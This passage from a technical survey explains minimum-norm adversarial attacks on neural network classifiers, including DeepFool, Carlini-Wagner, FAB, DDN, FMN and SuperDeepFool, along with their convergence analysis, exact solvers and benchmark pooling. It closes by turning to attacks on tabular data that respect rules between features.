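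The DeepFool paper also showed that the size of the perturbations matters when training on adversarial examples. Five extra rounds of training on DeepFool's examples lowered LeNet's test error on MNIST from 1 to 0.8 percent, while training on fast-gradient examples raised it to 4.4 percent. The paper attributes the increase to overly large perturbations, which can make a "1" really look like a "7", so the network learns from wrong labels. Consistent with this, doubling or tripling DeepFool's perturbations made the trained networks less robust.

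### Newton's method with more unknowns than equations

For two classes, DeepFool is Newton's method applied to the single equation f(x) = 0 in many unknowns. With one unknown, Newton's method replaces the function by its tangent and moves to the tangent's zero. With many unknowns, the tangent has a plane of zeros, and the method moves to the nearest one. Numerical analysts call this the normal flow algorithm. Polyak and Tremba (2017), in *Solving underdetermined nonlinear equations by Newton-like method*, trace an explicit form of it to a 1966 paper by Ben-Israel.

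The equation does not include the distance from the original input. Each step is the shortest from the current point, but the final point may not be the solution closest to the original input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge this, calling their algorithm greedy and "not guaranteed to converge to the optimal perturbation". Polyak and Tremba also say that their solution may not be the closest to the starting point, and they list a method for finding the closest one as future work.

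The parabola from the previous section, f = 1 − x₂ + x₁², shows the effect when the original input is (0.5, 0). The score there is 1.25 and the gradient is (1, −1), so the first step leads to (−0.125, 0.625). The next two steps lead to (−0.033, 0.993) and (−0.0325, 1.0011), where the score is within a millionth of zero. This last point is 1.134 from the input, while the closest boundary point, (0.164, 1.027), is 1.080 away.

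The first step followed the gradient at the input, which took it too far to the left, and no later step corrected this. After the 2 percent overshoot, the perturbation has length 1.157, which is 7 percent more than necessary. It fails the cosine test, because the cosine of the angle between it and the boundary's normal is only 0.85. HL-RF would not settle at the closest point either, because distance times curvature is about 1.85 there.

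Convergence to a closest point requires a different algorithm and theorem. *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack* (2019) contains such a theorem for its method, but the theorem applies only near a single local minimum of the distance.

### When the steps reach the boundary

Reaching any boundary point at all requires conditions on f. Suppose that the gradient is Lipschitz with constant L, meaning that it changes by at most L per unit of distance, and that its length is never below ζ. A step cancels the linear part of f, so only the effect of curvature remains:

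|f(x_{i+1})| ≤ (L/2)‖r_i‖² ≤ L·f(x_i)² / (2ζ²).

Let q_i = L|f(x_i)|/(2ζ²). The inequality then becomes q_{i+1} ≤ q_i². If q₀ is below 1, the upper bounds shrink very fast, for example from 0.5 to 0.25, 0.06 and 0.004. Polyak and Tremba prove convergence when q₀ < 1 and the bounds on the gradient hold in a ball around the starting point large enough to contain all the steps. *Simple Varieties for Empirical Points* (Fassino and Torrente, 2010) restates the older theorem by Walker and Watson that the DeepFool paper cites. For a single equation with a Lipschitz gradient, this theorem leads to the same condition on q₀.

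The condition is sufficient but not necessary. On the parabola, L is 2 and ζ is 1, so q₀ is 1.25 and the theorem does not cover the starting point. After one step, q is 0.39, and the theorem guarantees convergence from there.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues later gave a convergence proposition specifically for DeepFool. They assume a Lipschitz gradient, a gradient length of at least ζ inside a ball of radius ε around the input, and a boundary point inside that ball. Their remaining condition, with L for the Lipschitz constant, is

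ε < (ζ/L)².

The condition can't be right as printed, because it compares ζ/L, which is a length, with the square of a length. Whether it holds therefore depends on the units of the features, but DeepFool's path doesn't, as long as all features are rescaled together.

An example with one feature confirms the problem. Let f(x) = arctan(x/100), with x in cents, and start from 150. In the ball of radius 160, ζ is about 0.00094 and L about 0.000065, so (ζ/L)² is about 211 and the printed condition holds. But repeated steps go from 150 to −169, 232 and −511, each farther from the boundary at zero. In dollars, the same ball has radius 1.6 and (ζ/L)² is 0.021, so the condition fails. DeepFool's sign test would stop the iteration at −169, giving a perturbation of 319, although a perturbation of 150 reaches the boundary.

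The proof in their appendix contains the same mistake. It derives εL²/ζ² as the ratio of successive step lengths, but then asserts that a different expression, Lε/ζ², is below 1. A ratio of lengths must be dimensionless, and neither expression is. The correct inequality is ‖r_{i+1}‖ ≤ (L/(2ζ))·‖r_i‖². The condition ε < ζ/L, without the square, is therefore sufficient if the gradient bounds hold in a ball that contains every step. The proposition's ball of radius ε may be too small to contain them all.

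Networks with rectified linear units, which output max(0, t), violate the Lipschitz assumption because their gradient jumps at kinks. These networks are piecewise affine, so DeepFool finishes in one step if the current point and the next lie in the same piece. For more general functions with kinks, *A Newton-type Method for Non-smooth Under-determined Systems of Equations* (2025) uses a generalised derivative and proves convergence from points close enough to the solution set. Again, the limit is a solution but not necessarily the closest one.

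### Positive minima and vanishing gradients

A positive lower bound on the gradient's length rules out local minima where f is positive, since the gradient is zero at any local minimum. If f has such a minimum, DeepFool can cycle around it indefinitely. For example, f(x) = x³ − 2x + 2 has a local minimum of 0.91 at x = 0.82, and its only zero is at −1.77. At x = 0, f is 2 and its slope is −2, so DeepFool steps to 1. At x = 1, f and its slope are both 1, so DeepFool steps back to 0. It repeats these two steps without ever reaching a point where f changes sign. Nearby starting points, such as 0.1, converge to the same cycle.

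When DeepFool found no small perturbation for an image, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, repeatedly added Gaussian noise to the image and reran the attack until it succeeded. In the cubic example, a little noise would not help because the cycle attracts nearby points, but enough noise would eventually move the starting point to one from which the steps reach −1.77.

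Polyak and Tremba instead shorten each step to a fraction min(1, ζ²/(L|f|)) of its length, and prove that this converges from any starting point if the two gradient bounds hold everywhere. When the constants are unknown, an adaptive version shortens a step until |f| falls sufficiently. This stops the arctangent example from diverging. On the cubic it ends the cycle, but the search then converges to the local minimum, where the classifier is still correct. That minimum is an infeasible stationary point, meaning that it violates a constraint and no small move from it reduces the violation to first order.

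The gradient can also become tiny without any minimum nearby, as when f is a probability close to 0 or 1. Let f(x) = σ(x) − ½, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, and start from x = 10. The boundary is at x = 0, a distance of 10. At the starting point f is almost ½ and its slope is 0.000045, so DeepFool's first step is about 11,000 long. The step crosses the boundary, so the sign test accepts it. With f(x) = x, which gives the same decisions, one step would land exactly on the boundary.

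The example also shows a limitation of a proposal in *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming* (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018). The paper suggests measuring robustness by averaging |f|/‖∇f‖, the length of DeepFool's first step. This ratio is the one-step index that Hasofer and Lind replaced in 1974. For the logistic score, it is 1,100 times the true distance.

Neural networks usually compute probabilities by applying the softmax function to raw outputs called logits. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that a well-known defence, defensive distillation, worked through its effect on this step. It trains a network with its logits divided by a constant, here 100, and removes the division afterwards. This raises the average l1 norm of the logits from 5.8 to 482. The probabilities are then so close to 0 and 1 that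 their gradients round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

Defensive distillation had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95 to 0.5 percent. L-BFGS and DeepFool made no progress on the distilled networks, but the decision boundaries were still close to the images. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every image, with an average distance to the easiest wrong class of 1.7 on MNIST and 0.36 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.36 and 0.17 for the undefended networks.

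### A loss that stops at the boundary

Carlini and Wagner kept the penalty approach of 2013 but changed the loss. Let Z_k be the logit of class k and q the class the attacker wants. The attack minimises

‖δ‖² + ρ·max( max_{k≠q} Z_k(x+δ) − Z_q(x+δ), 0 ),

where ρ is a penalty parameter. The second term measures by how much the chosen class is behind, and it is zero once that class has caught up. An optional setting lets it fall below zero, for attackers who want a confident misclassification.

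Because the loss is zero past the boundary, ρ does not have to be exact. In the two-feature example without its rule, the objective is ‖δ‖² + ρ·max(f, 0). The minimiser is (1.5, 1.5) at ρ = 1, which is still correctly classified, and (2, 2), the closest boundary point, for every ρ of 2 or more. But with the cross-entropy loss of 2013, only one value of the weight led to the boundary.

Computing the loss from logits matters as much as cutting it off at the boundary. Suppose the logistic example uses the loss max(σ(x) − ½, 0), weighted by ρ, and penalizes the plain norm, as the 2013 attack does. For any ρ above 20, the best solution is the boundary point at distance 10. But gradient descent leaves x = 10 only if ρ times the slope of the loss exceeds 1, which requires a ρ of about 22,000. The slope then grows to ¼ as x approaches the boundary, where the weighted loss has a gradient more than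 5,000 times that of the norm. If the loss is max(x, 0) instead, any ρ above 1 both starts the search and puts the minimum at the boundary.

Carlini and Wagner explain their measurements in essentially this way. They tested seven losses on 1,000 MNIST attacks with random target classes. Three losses that cut off differences in probability succeeded in only 44 to 55 percent of cases when combined with their preferred treatment of the pixel range. The average ρ for one of these was a million. Cross-entropy always succeeded, but with a mean distance of 4.35, compared with 3.47 for the logit loss.

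They used binary search to set ρ to the smallest value that produced a misclassification. In their tests the search ran for 20 rounds, each with 10,000 iterations of Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes. In 70 percent of cases, the smallest successful ρ gave a perturbation within 5 percent of the best they found for any ρ, and in 98 percent of cases it was within 30 percent.

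In practice the perturbations grew longer when ρ exceeded 1, although a larger ρ would do no harm if the solver found global minima. With a large ρ, the first steps mainly reduce the loss and the norm has little effect on them, so the search reaches the boundary at a point that is not the closest. To reduce the risk of a poor local minimum, the attack can also start from several random points in a ball whose radius is the best distance found so far.

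The attack found much smaller perturbations than DeepFool. With the easiest target class, its mean distance was 1.36 against DeepFool's 2.11 on MNIST, 0.17 against 0.85 on CIFAR-10, and 0.32 against 0.91 on ImageNet. Trying several targets and keeping the best explains only part of the difference, because on MNIST and CIFAR-10 the attack beat DeepFool even with a randomly chosen target.

The CIFAR-10 figure for DeepFool comes from Carlini and Wagner's reimplementation and may be too high, since Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues later reported a median of 0.15 for DeepFool on the same architecture. Carlini and Wagner's attack gave better results, but they reported that it was 10 to 100 times slower than most earlier l2 and l∞ attacks.

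### Removing the pixel box

Adam has no built-in way of keeping pixels between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner therefore replaced each pixel by a function of a new variable v_i that can take any value:

x_i + δ_i = ½(tanh v_i + 1).

The hyperbolic tangent lies strictly between −1 and 1, so every v gives a valid image, and any unconstrained solver can search over v.

They compared the change of variables with two alternatives. One clips the pixels after every step, which can disturb solvers that carry momentum between steps. The other clips inside the loss function, where a pixel that has gone far out of range has zero gradient and may never return. With the logit loss and random targets, the mean distances were 3.47 for the change of variables, 3.41 for clipping after each step and 4.11 for clipping inside the loss. The attack's strength therefore did not come from the change of variables, although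 it is convenient.

The change of variables also shrinks gradients near the limits of the pixel range. The derivative of a pixel p with respect to its variable v is 2p(1−p), which is only about 0.002 for a nearly black pixel of 0.001. A pixel of exactly 0 or 1 would need an infinite v, so Carlini and Wagner stretch the range very slightly. Real images also allow only 256 levels per colour channel. The attack searches over continuous values and rounds afterwards. If rounding makes the attack fail, it adjusts single pixels until the attack works again.

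The method works because each pixel has its own fixed interval, and one formula maps the whole number line smoothly onto it. It extends to a feature constraint g_j(x+δ) ≤ b_j only if someone can write down a smooth map whose outputs are exactly the valid inputs, which is sometimes easy. For a loan, an attacker can choose the amount, rate and term freely and compute the instalment from them. For the traffic records, setting bytes = 1500·packets·σ(v) enforces the limit on packet size.

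But many rules share features. Substitution works if the rules can be ordered so that each one determines or limits a new feature in terms of earlier ones. With 360 rules on 756 features, there may be no such order, and a general nonlinear g_j may have no explicit solution for any feature. A continuous substitution also cannot cover a feasible set made of separate pieces, because it maps the connected space of all v to a connected set. For example, it cannot produce loan terms of both 36 and 60 months without also producing the terms between them.

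Even where a map exists, the search has difficulty when the solution lies on the boundary of a constraint. For positive features, substituting x₁ = e^(v₁) and x₂ = 2e^(−v₁)σ(v₂) enforces x₁·x₂ ≤ 2 automatically. The smallest valid perturbation in the example reaches the boundary x₁·x₂ = 2, which requires σ(v₂) = 1. The search can only approach this point by increasing v₂ without limit, while the gradient in v₂ shrinks toward zero. For images, this affects only pixels that end up fully black or white, but under feature constraints the solution often lies on the boundary of one or more constraints.

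Polyak and Tremba describe a substitute that needs no explicit map. It turns each inequality into an equation by adding the square of a new variable s, here x₁·x₂ + s² = 2. This works for any differentiable g_j and can reach the boundary x₁·x₂ = 2, where s = 0. But the equation must still be solved, and the derivative of s² is zero at s = 0, so a search that starts on the boundary gets no first-order signal to leave it. They say that only extensive numerical tests can show whether the conversion is efficient.

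## Getting closer to the true minimum, 2017 to 2026

By 2016 an attacker could find a perturbation quickly with DeepFool, or a shorter one with Carlini and Wagner's much slower attack. Later attacks need far fewer gradients than Carlini and Wagner's and often find perturbations at least as short. They still handle only one side constraint, the box that keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. Because new attacks kept finding shorter perturbations, researchers also looked for ways to tell how far the results were from the minimum.

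### FAB: two projections and a step back

FAB, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, adds to DeepFool's steps the pull towards the original input that they lack. Croce and Hein describe it in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. Let z be the current point, which starts at the original input x. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Linearise the boundary with each rival class at z, and pick the linearised boundary closest to z. This is a plane.
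2. Find P(z), the point closest to z that lies both on the plane and in the box. Find P(x), the point closest to x that does the same.
3. Move to the weighted average (1 − a)·P(z) + a·P(x). The weight a is the distance from z to P(z), divided by the sum of that distance and the distance from x to P(x), but never more than 0.1.
4. If the classifier gets the new point wrong, record it if it is the closest to x so far, and then move a tenth of the way back to x.

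Ignoring the box constraint, P(z) is a DeepFool step and P(x) is an HL-RF step, so FAB takes a mixture of the two. The weight on P(x) shrinks as z nears the plane, because the linearisation at z is more accurate near z than near x. FAB also lengthens both steps by 5 percent to help them cross the boundary, and clips the result to the box. After the last iteration, it shrinks the best perturbation back towards the boundary with three steps of a modified binary search.

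The box constraint makes the projection slightly harder to compute than DeepFool's closed form. Suppose that two pixels have the values (0.8, 0.2) and that the score is f = 2.4 − 2x₁ − x₂. The closest point on the boundary is (1.04, 0.32), which lies outside the box. Clipping gives (1, 0.32), where f is still 0.08 and the class has not changed. The closest boundary point inside the box is (1, 0.4). FAB can find it by moving both pixels in proportion to the weights 2 and 1, holding the first when it reaches 1, and moving the second until f is zero. For d pixels, sorting the step sizes at which they reach their limits keeps the computation time proportional to d·log d. If the plane misses the box, FAB goes to the corner of the box nearest to the plane.

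The step back matters as much as the averaging. Without it, z would settle on the boundary, the weight a would fall to zero, and the search would stop wherever it happened to be. With it, z starts each iteration about a tenth of the way inside, so a is about 1/11. Let β be the distance to the closest boundary point, κ the curvature there and u a small sideways error. Stepping back reduces the error to 0.9u. Projecting z then multiplies it by about 1 − 0.1βκ, and projecting x multiplies it by −βκ, as in the HL-RF iteration. The weighted average is

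0.9·[(10/11)(1 − 0.1βκ) − (1/11)βκ]·u ≈ (0.82 − 0.16βκ)·u.

The error therefore shrinks as long as βκ is below about 11, whereas full HL-RF steps require βκ below 1. But progress on nearly flat boundaries is slower than with full steps, because each iteration removes only about a fifth of the error.

On the parabola f = 1 − x₂ + x₁² with the original input (0.5, 0), DeepFool stops at a distance of 1.134, while the closest boundary point is 1.080 away. Five iterations of FAB with Croce and Hein's usual settings give a perturbation of length 1.084 after it is shrunk onto the boundary.

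Croce and Hein compared l2 attacks on six networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, at five perturbation budgets each. For each attack, the table shows the average robust accuracy it left over the 30 combinations and its largest gap to the best attack on any one combination. Lower is better in both columns.

| Attack | Average robust accuracy (%) | Largest shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 56.1 | 91.4 |
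| Carlini-Wagner | 45.1 | 65.4 |
| Projected gradient descent, 100 restarts | 44.9 | 64.8 |
| Linear Region Attack | 37.0 | 13.6 |
| FAB, 10 restarts | 36.4 | 8.4 |
| FAB, 100 restarts | 35.6 | 1.6 |

The second column is more useful for choosing an attack. DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and projected gradient descent each overestimated the robustness of at least one network by more than 60 points. FAB's lead did not extend to the larger images of Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, where projected gradient descent left an average accuracy of 31.8 percent and FAB left 33.2 percent.

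FAB's path does not change when all the network's outputs are multiplied by a positive constant or have a constant added to them. Croce and Hein show why this is useful by attacking a defended CIFAR-10 network in the l∞ norm. Projected gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss left a robust accuracy of 90.2 percent. When they divided the network's outputs by a million, which changes no decisions, the same attack left 12.9 percent, or 2.5 percent with a better step size. FAB left 0.3 percent without any rescaling. FAB is not invariant to nonlinear changes to the score, such as cubing it, because they alter the linearised distances.

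Each iteration needs a gradient for every class, which takes a lot of computation with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Croce and Hein therefore offer a version that targets one rival class per run, starting with the one with the highest output at x. Under feature constraints that choice could be poor, because the constraints can make a different rival class the nearest.

### FAB's projection with feature constraints

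FAB needs little change to handle linear feature constraints. A quadratic program finds the closest point on a plane that satisfies a set of linear inequalities. The averaging and the step back keep the point valid, because when the constraints are linear, any point on a straight line between two valid points is valid. Only the 5 percent overshoot can leave the valid region, and a second quadratic program can replace the clipping that brings the point back. Each iteration then solves two or three quadratic programs instead of sorting a list.

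With a nonlinear g_j, the projection generally has no closed form and is itself a constrained minimum-norm problem. The average of two valid points can also be invalid. Under the rule x₁·x₂ ≤ 2, both (2 + √2, 2 − √2) and (2 − √2, 2 + √2) are valid, but their midpoint is (2, 2), where the product is 4. An attacker could linearise the rule along with the score, but the resulting point might not be valid.

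### DDN and FMN: adjusting a norm budget

DDN and FMN adjust a norm budget ε at every step. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) introduces DDN to avoid Carlini and Wagner's penalty parameter, whose best value on MNIST ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ depending on the image. DDN takes a step in the direction that raises the cross-entropy loss, rescales the whole perturbation to length ε and clips the pixels. It lowers ε by 5 percent if the classifier gets the current image wrong and raises it by 5 percent otherwise. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor and colleagues) generalises the idea to other norms with FMN, which shortens a perturbation longer than ε but leaves a shorter one unchanged. FMN uses the difference between logits as its loss and makes smaller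 changes to ε as the search goes on. Until it first fools the classifier, it sets ε to the current norm plus the linearised distance to the boundary.

On 1,000 MNIST images, DDN reached a mean norm of 1.456 in 1.5 seconds, using 100 gradients per image. Carlini and Wagner's attack reached 1.396, but took 857 seconds and about 54,000 gradients. On ImageNet, Rony and colleagues found DDN both faster and better, with a mean of 0.383 after 100 gradients, compared with 0.469 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. DeepFool had the lowest median there, 0.266, compared with 0.319 for DDN's longest run. This may be because DDN rounds every image to 256 levels per channel, which removes any change below 0.002. A perturbation of norm 0.32 spread evenly over an image's 268,203 values would change each by only 0.0006, so DDN has to concentrate its perturbation on fewer values.

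Both attacks need a way to return to the valid region after each step. In the two-feature example, they would replace clipping with a move to the nearest point where x₁·x₂ ≤ 2. From (1, 1), the gradient step follows the diagonal, and the nearest valid point is (√2, √2), where the classifier is still correct. Any further gradient step shorter than 2 leads back to the same point, however large ε becomes. A small sideways displacement would let the search move away from this point, since the score falls in both directions along the curve x₁·x₂ = 2.

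Enforcing constraints during the search still works better than enforcing them afterwards. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) modified three l1 attacks, including FMN, to limit the change to any single pixel value. They projected exactly onto the combined constraints after every step. This preserved up to 88 percentage points more attack success than clipping a finished perturbation, because the search could move the forbidden part of the change to other pixels. Their constraints form a convex set that is fast to project onto, which is usually not true of nonlinear feature constraints.

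### SuperDeepFool

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues re-examined DeepFool and found errors in both the length and the direction of its perturbations. Many were longer than necessary in their own direction. On a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, most still fooled the network after being shrunk by several percent. The errors in direction were worse. On the cosine test, where a smallest perturbation scores 1, DeepFool scored 0.89 on LeNet, a small early network. It scored only 0.14 on the ResNet-18, an angle of about 82 degrees, which means its perturbations there were almost parallel to the boundary.

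A line search shrinks a perturbation until it ends on the boundary, which corrects its length but not its direction. On a Wide ResNet, a larger network for CIFAR-10, it reduced DeepFool's typical norm from 0.19 to 0.16. SuperDeepFool's typical norm was 0.10 even without a line search.

SuperDeepFool runs DeepFool until it crosses the boundary and then replaces the perturbation δ by its projection onto the gradient at that point:

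δ_new = [∇f(x+δ)·δ] ∇f(x+δ) / ‖∇f(x+δ)‖².

The projection multiplies the length of δ by the cosine of the angle between δ and the gradient, so it cannot lengthen the perturbation. If the projected point has the original class, the algorithm repeats both stages, starting with DeepFool, which extends the perturbation to the boundary again. Otherwise the algorithm stops.

The HL-RF step is the same as SuperDeepFool's projection, except that its bracket also subtracts f(x+δ). The two steps are identical on the boundary, where f(x+δ) is zero. Elsewhere they differ by −f∇f/‖∇f‖², which is a DeepFool step, so a single HL-RF step is a projection plus a DeepFool step, both computed from the same gradient. SuperDeepFool performs them separately and repeats the DeepFool step until it reaches the boundary.

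The separation does not remove HL-RF's instability. DeepFool steps near the boundary are almost perpendicular to it, so they hardly change a small sideways error. Each projection still multiplies that error by about −βκ. On the parabola with input (0.5, 0), where βκ is about 1.85 at the closest point, SuperDeepFool's boundary points end up alternating between (−0.05, 1.00) and (0.37, 1.14). Both are about 1.144 from the input, slightly farther than DeepFool's own answer and 6 percent farther than necessary. The projected points in between keep the original class, so they never trigger the algorithm's stopping test and the cycle continues.

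It is uncertain whether real networks have products this large. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report the average size of a network's second derivative divided by that of its gradient. This ratio bounds the curvature of the boundary if both derivatives are of the score. It was 74 for a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, 4.3 for one trained on DDN's adversarial examples and 1.7 for one trained on SuperDeepFool's. Multiplying by typical minimum distances of 0.09, 0.73 and 1.01 gives about 6.7, 3.2 and 1.7. These are rough upper limits, taken at the inputs and not at the boundary, so the actual products could well be below 1, but the estimates do not rule out cycling.

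In practice, the change raised the average cosine from 0.14 to 0.72 on the ResNet-18 and from 0.21 to 0.80 on the Wide ResNet. SuperDeepFool's median norm on the Wide ResNet was 0.09, compared with 0.26 for DeepFool, 0.11 for FAB and 0.12 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. SuperDeepFool needed 25 gradients per image, while Carlini and Wagner's attack needed 90,000. On a normally trained ImageNet network, the medians were 0.09 for SuperDeepFool, 0.10 for FAB and 0.31 for DeepFool.

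The hardest test was an MNIST network trained so that its robustness could be proved. In this table, ALMA is an augmented Lagrangian attack.

| Attack | Success (%) | Median l2 norm | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 93.4 | 5.31 | 43 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 4.63 | – | 90,000 |
| FAB | 99.98 | 3.34 | 10,000 |
| DDN | 99.27 | 1.46 | 1,000 |
| FMN | 89.08 | 1.34 | 1,000 |
| SuperDeepFool | 100 | 1.37 | 52 |
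| ALMA | 100 | 1.26 | 1,000 |

SuperDeepFool succeeded on every image with a twentieth of the gradients that ALMA used. However, 1.37 is probably far from the minimum, because Pintor and colleagues had earlier found smaller perturbations on what appears to be the same network. When they tried many settings and kept the best result for each image, DDN reached a median of 0.79 and FMN 0.94. Even with one setting for all images, DDN reached 1.15.

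The cosines also suggest that SuperDeepFool often stops before reaching a minimum. On a flat boundary, a perturbation with cosine 0.72 is 39 percent longer than the shortest one, since 1/0.72 is about 1.39. Pixels held at 0 or 1 can lower the cosine even at a true minimum, so they may partly explain the low values.

SuperDeepFool enforces the box constraint by clipping, and it has no natural way to include feature constraints. Its projection steers every perturbation towards a cosine of 1, so in the two-feature example it goes straight to the invalid point (2, 2).

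### Exact solvers

A network of rectified linear units is piecewise affine, which makes an exact answer possible in principle. Croce and Hein point to two such methods, the solver Reluplex of Katz and colleagues (2017) and a mixed-integer program by Tjeng and colleagues (2019). A mixed-integer program describes each unit's output v = max(0, t) with a switch s that is either 0 or 1. If t is known to lie between −m and M, the conditions are

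v ≥ 0, v ≥ t, v ≤ M·s, v ≤ t + m(1 − s).

Setting a switch s to 1 forces v = t, and setting it to 0 forces v = 0. Once every switch is fixed, the network is affine and the closest misclassified point is the solution of a quadratic program. The solver can avoid trying every combination by letting some switches take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a lower bound on the distance for a whole group of combinations. It discards the group if that bound exceeds the size of the smallest perturbation found so far. Once it has discarded all the other combinations, it has proved that the remaining perturbation is the smallest.

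The number of combinations doubles with each undecided unit, so 30 units allow about a billion. In *Asymmetries in Adversarial Settings*, Marro used exact attacks to build the UG100 dataset from six small networks, three for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10. Such datasets can show how far ordinary attacks are from the minimum, but only for networks much smaller than those people usually want to assess.

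Of the three checks in this section, exact solvers handle feature constraints most directly. A linear rule, such as the limit of 1,500 bytes per packet, adds one line to the program. Switches can also express rules that have no useful gradient. If a loan must run for 36 or 60 months, the term is 36 + 24s, where the switch s is 0 or 1. For the web addresses, the conditions "http" count ≤ M·s and slash count ≥ s require a slash whenever "http" appears, where M is now the largest possible "http" count.

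Products of features are harder to handle. The instalment formula is linear when the rate and term are fixed, and two switches can cover two possible terms. If the rate also varies, the formula becomes a nonlinear equality, which a mixed-integer quadratic solver can handle only through a piecewise linear approximation. The solution is then exact only for the approximation, so someone still has to check it against the real formula.

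A solver that runs out of time is also useful, since it still has its lower bound. An attack cannot supply one.

### Distances with a proved error

For larger networks, the distance can instead be estimated with less computation and a proved limit on the error. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, propose two fast strategies for finding the perturbation and derive how far the estimated distance can be from the true one. In their experiments, the estimates were accurate for inputs close to the boundary.

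Closeness to the boundary matters because the gradient can change direction less over a shorter distance. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues restate a result by Brau and colleagues that, for any chosen angle, the gradients at an input and at its closest boundary point differ by less than that angle if the input is near enough to the boundary. The result requires a continuous gradient that does not vanish near the boundary, and it does not specify how near the input must be.

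A limit on how much the gradient changes direction also bounds the true distance from an input to the decision boundary. Suppose a correctly classified input has a positive score, and the score first reaches zero at distance t along a straight line against the gradient. Suppose also that within distance t of the input, the gradient never turns by more than an angle θ, which is less than 90 degrees. From the boundary point, the score then rises in every direction within 90° − θ of the direction back to the input. These directions form a cone that contains no misclassified points near the input. The largest ball around the input that fits in the cone has radius t·cos θ, so the true distance lies between t·cos θ and t.

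For the parabola f = 1 − x₂ + x₁² and the input (0.5, 1), the straight search reaches the boundary at distance t = 0.189. Within that distance the gradient turns by at most 13.2 degrees, so the true distance is at least 0.184. The true distance is 0.188. From (0.5, 0), which is farther from the boundary, the straight line never meets the boundary, so the method gives no estimate.

Proving a limit on how far the gradient turns is difficult for a neural network. Measuring the gradient at sampled points is not enough, especially in networks of rectified linear units, whose gradients jump at kinks.

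*A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) instead searches a grid of inputs, assuming a known limit on how fast each class output can change. Every input lies within half a grid spacing of some grid point. If the predicted class at each grid point leads by too much to be overtaken within that distance, every input has the same class as its nearest grid point. The shortest misclassified grid perturbation then exceeds the true minimum by at most half a grid spacing.

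The condition can require a very fine grid, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of features. Three features with 100 levels each give a million points, but the 784 pixels of an MNIST image give 2⁷⁸⁴ points even with only two levels each.

Proved lower bounds remain correct when feature constraints are added, because constraints only remove candidate points and so cannot reduce the minimum distance. The bounds may become loose, however. In the two-feature example, the exact distance without the constraint is 1.41, while the true distance with it is 2.45. Upper bounds may not hold, because the misclassified point used to establish them may violate a constraint. A grid search can discard invalid points, but a nonlinear equality such as the instalment formula may hold at almost none of the grid points.

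### Pooling attacks

When a network is too large for researchers to prove the minimum norm, they run many attacks and keep the shortest perturbation for each input, because different attacks do best on different images. Rony and colleagues found a mean norm of 2.08 with Carlini-Wagner and 1.84 with DDN on an MNIST network trained to resist attacks. Taking the shortest result for each image from these two attacks and DeepFool reduced the mean to 1.69.

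Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks in AttackBench. Their software counts every forward and backward pass and stops an attack when it reaches its limit. It also keeps the best adversarial example the attack has produced, since many implementations return only the last one. They found that implementations of the same attack could give very different results, and identified five programming errors.

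The pool's shortest distance for each image provides a reference for scoring each attack. AttackBench defines the score, called optimality, through areas under curves of robust accuracy, but the definition reduces to a simple sum over the correctly classified images:

optimality = Σ max(ε₀ − d_i, 0) / Σ (ε₀ − d_i*).

Here d_i is the distance the attack finds for image i, d_i* is the shortest distance any attack in the pool finds for that image, and ε₀ is the largest of the d_i*. An attack scores 1 if d_i = d_i* for every image.

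The score depends strongly on the most robust image. Suppose the pool finds a distance of 1 for 99 images, and an attack finds 2 for each of them. If the pool's distance for the hundredth image is 2, the attack scores 0. If that distance is 10 and the attack matches it, the attack scores 0.89. The hundredth image adds nothing to either sum, so an attack can miss the minimum for that image and still score 1. Scores are therefore easier to compare between attacks on one network than between networks.

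Scionis and colleagues call the pool's curve of robust accuracy the attack frontier and try to approach it with fewer passes. They start with no attacks and repeatedly give more passes to whichever attack improves average optimality most per extra pass. Some attacks get only 100 or 200 passes, because running them longer rarely shortens a perturbation.

They compared the resulting combinations with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on 13 defended networks that they had not used to choose the combinations. For the l2 norm, a combination with 4,000 passes matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566 passes. For the l1 norm, the number of networks on which a combination matched or beat AutoAttack rose from 8 with 4,000 passes to all 13 with 12,000.

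A strong set of attacks such as AutoAttack does not necessarily find the minimum perturbation. When Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues replaced the AutoAttack component that required the most computation with SuperDeepFool and tested six defended networks, robust accuracy fell by about 4 points on two of them. It rose by 0.8 points on another, where the new set missed adversarial examples that the original had found.

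The pool's frontier is an upper bound on the true distances, however large the pool is. An optimality of 1 means only that no other attack in the pool did better. Pintor and colleagues warn that most attacks are small variations of one technique and tend to fail together, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they have reached the minimum.

A pool of attacks can handle feature constraints if it checks that each candidate is valid before comparing distances. A pool of only image attacks might then find no valid candidates, as happened with projected gradient descent on the loan and botnet data. Any valid result can be compared with a proved lower bound, although the gap may be wide if the bound ignores the constraints.

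## Attacks that respect rules between features, 2019 to 2026

Most attacks on tabular data began as image attacks with rules added. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies that introduce such attacks. The earliest, from 2018, targeted network intrusion detection systems, and the first for tabular data in general followed in 2019. Of the 19 gradient-based attacks, 13 adapt an image attack.

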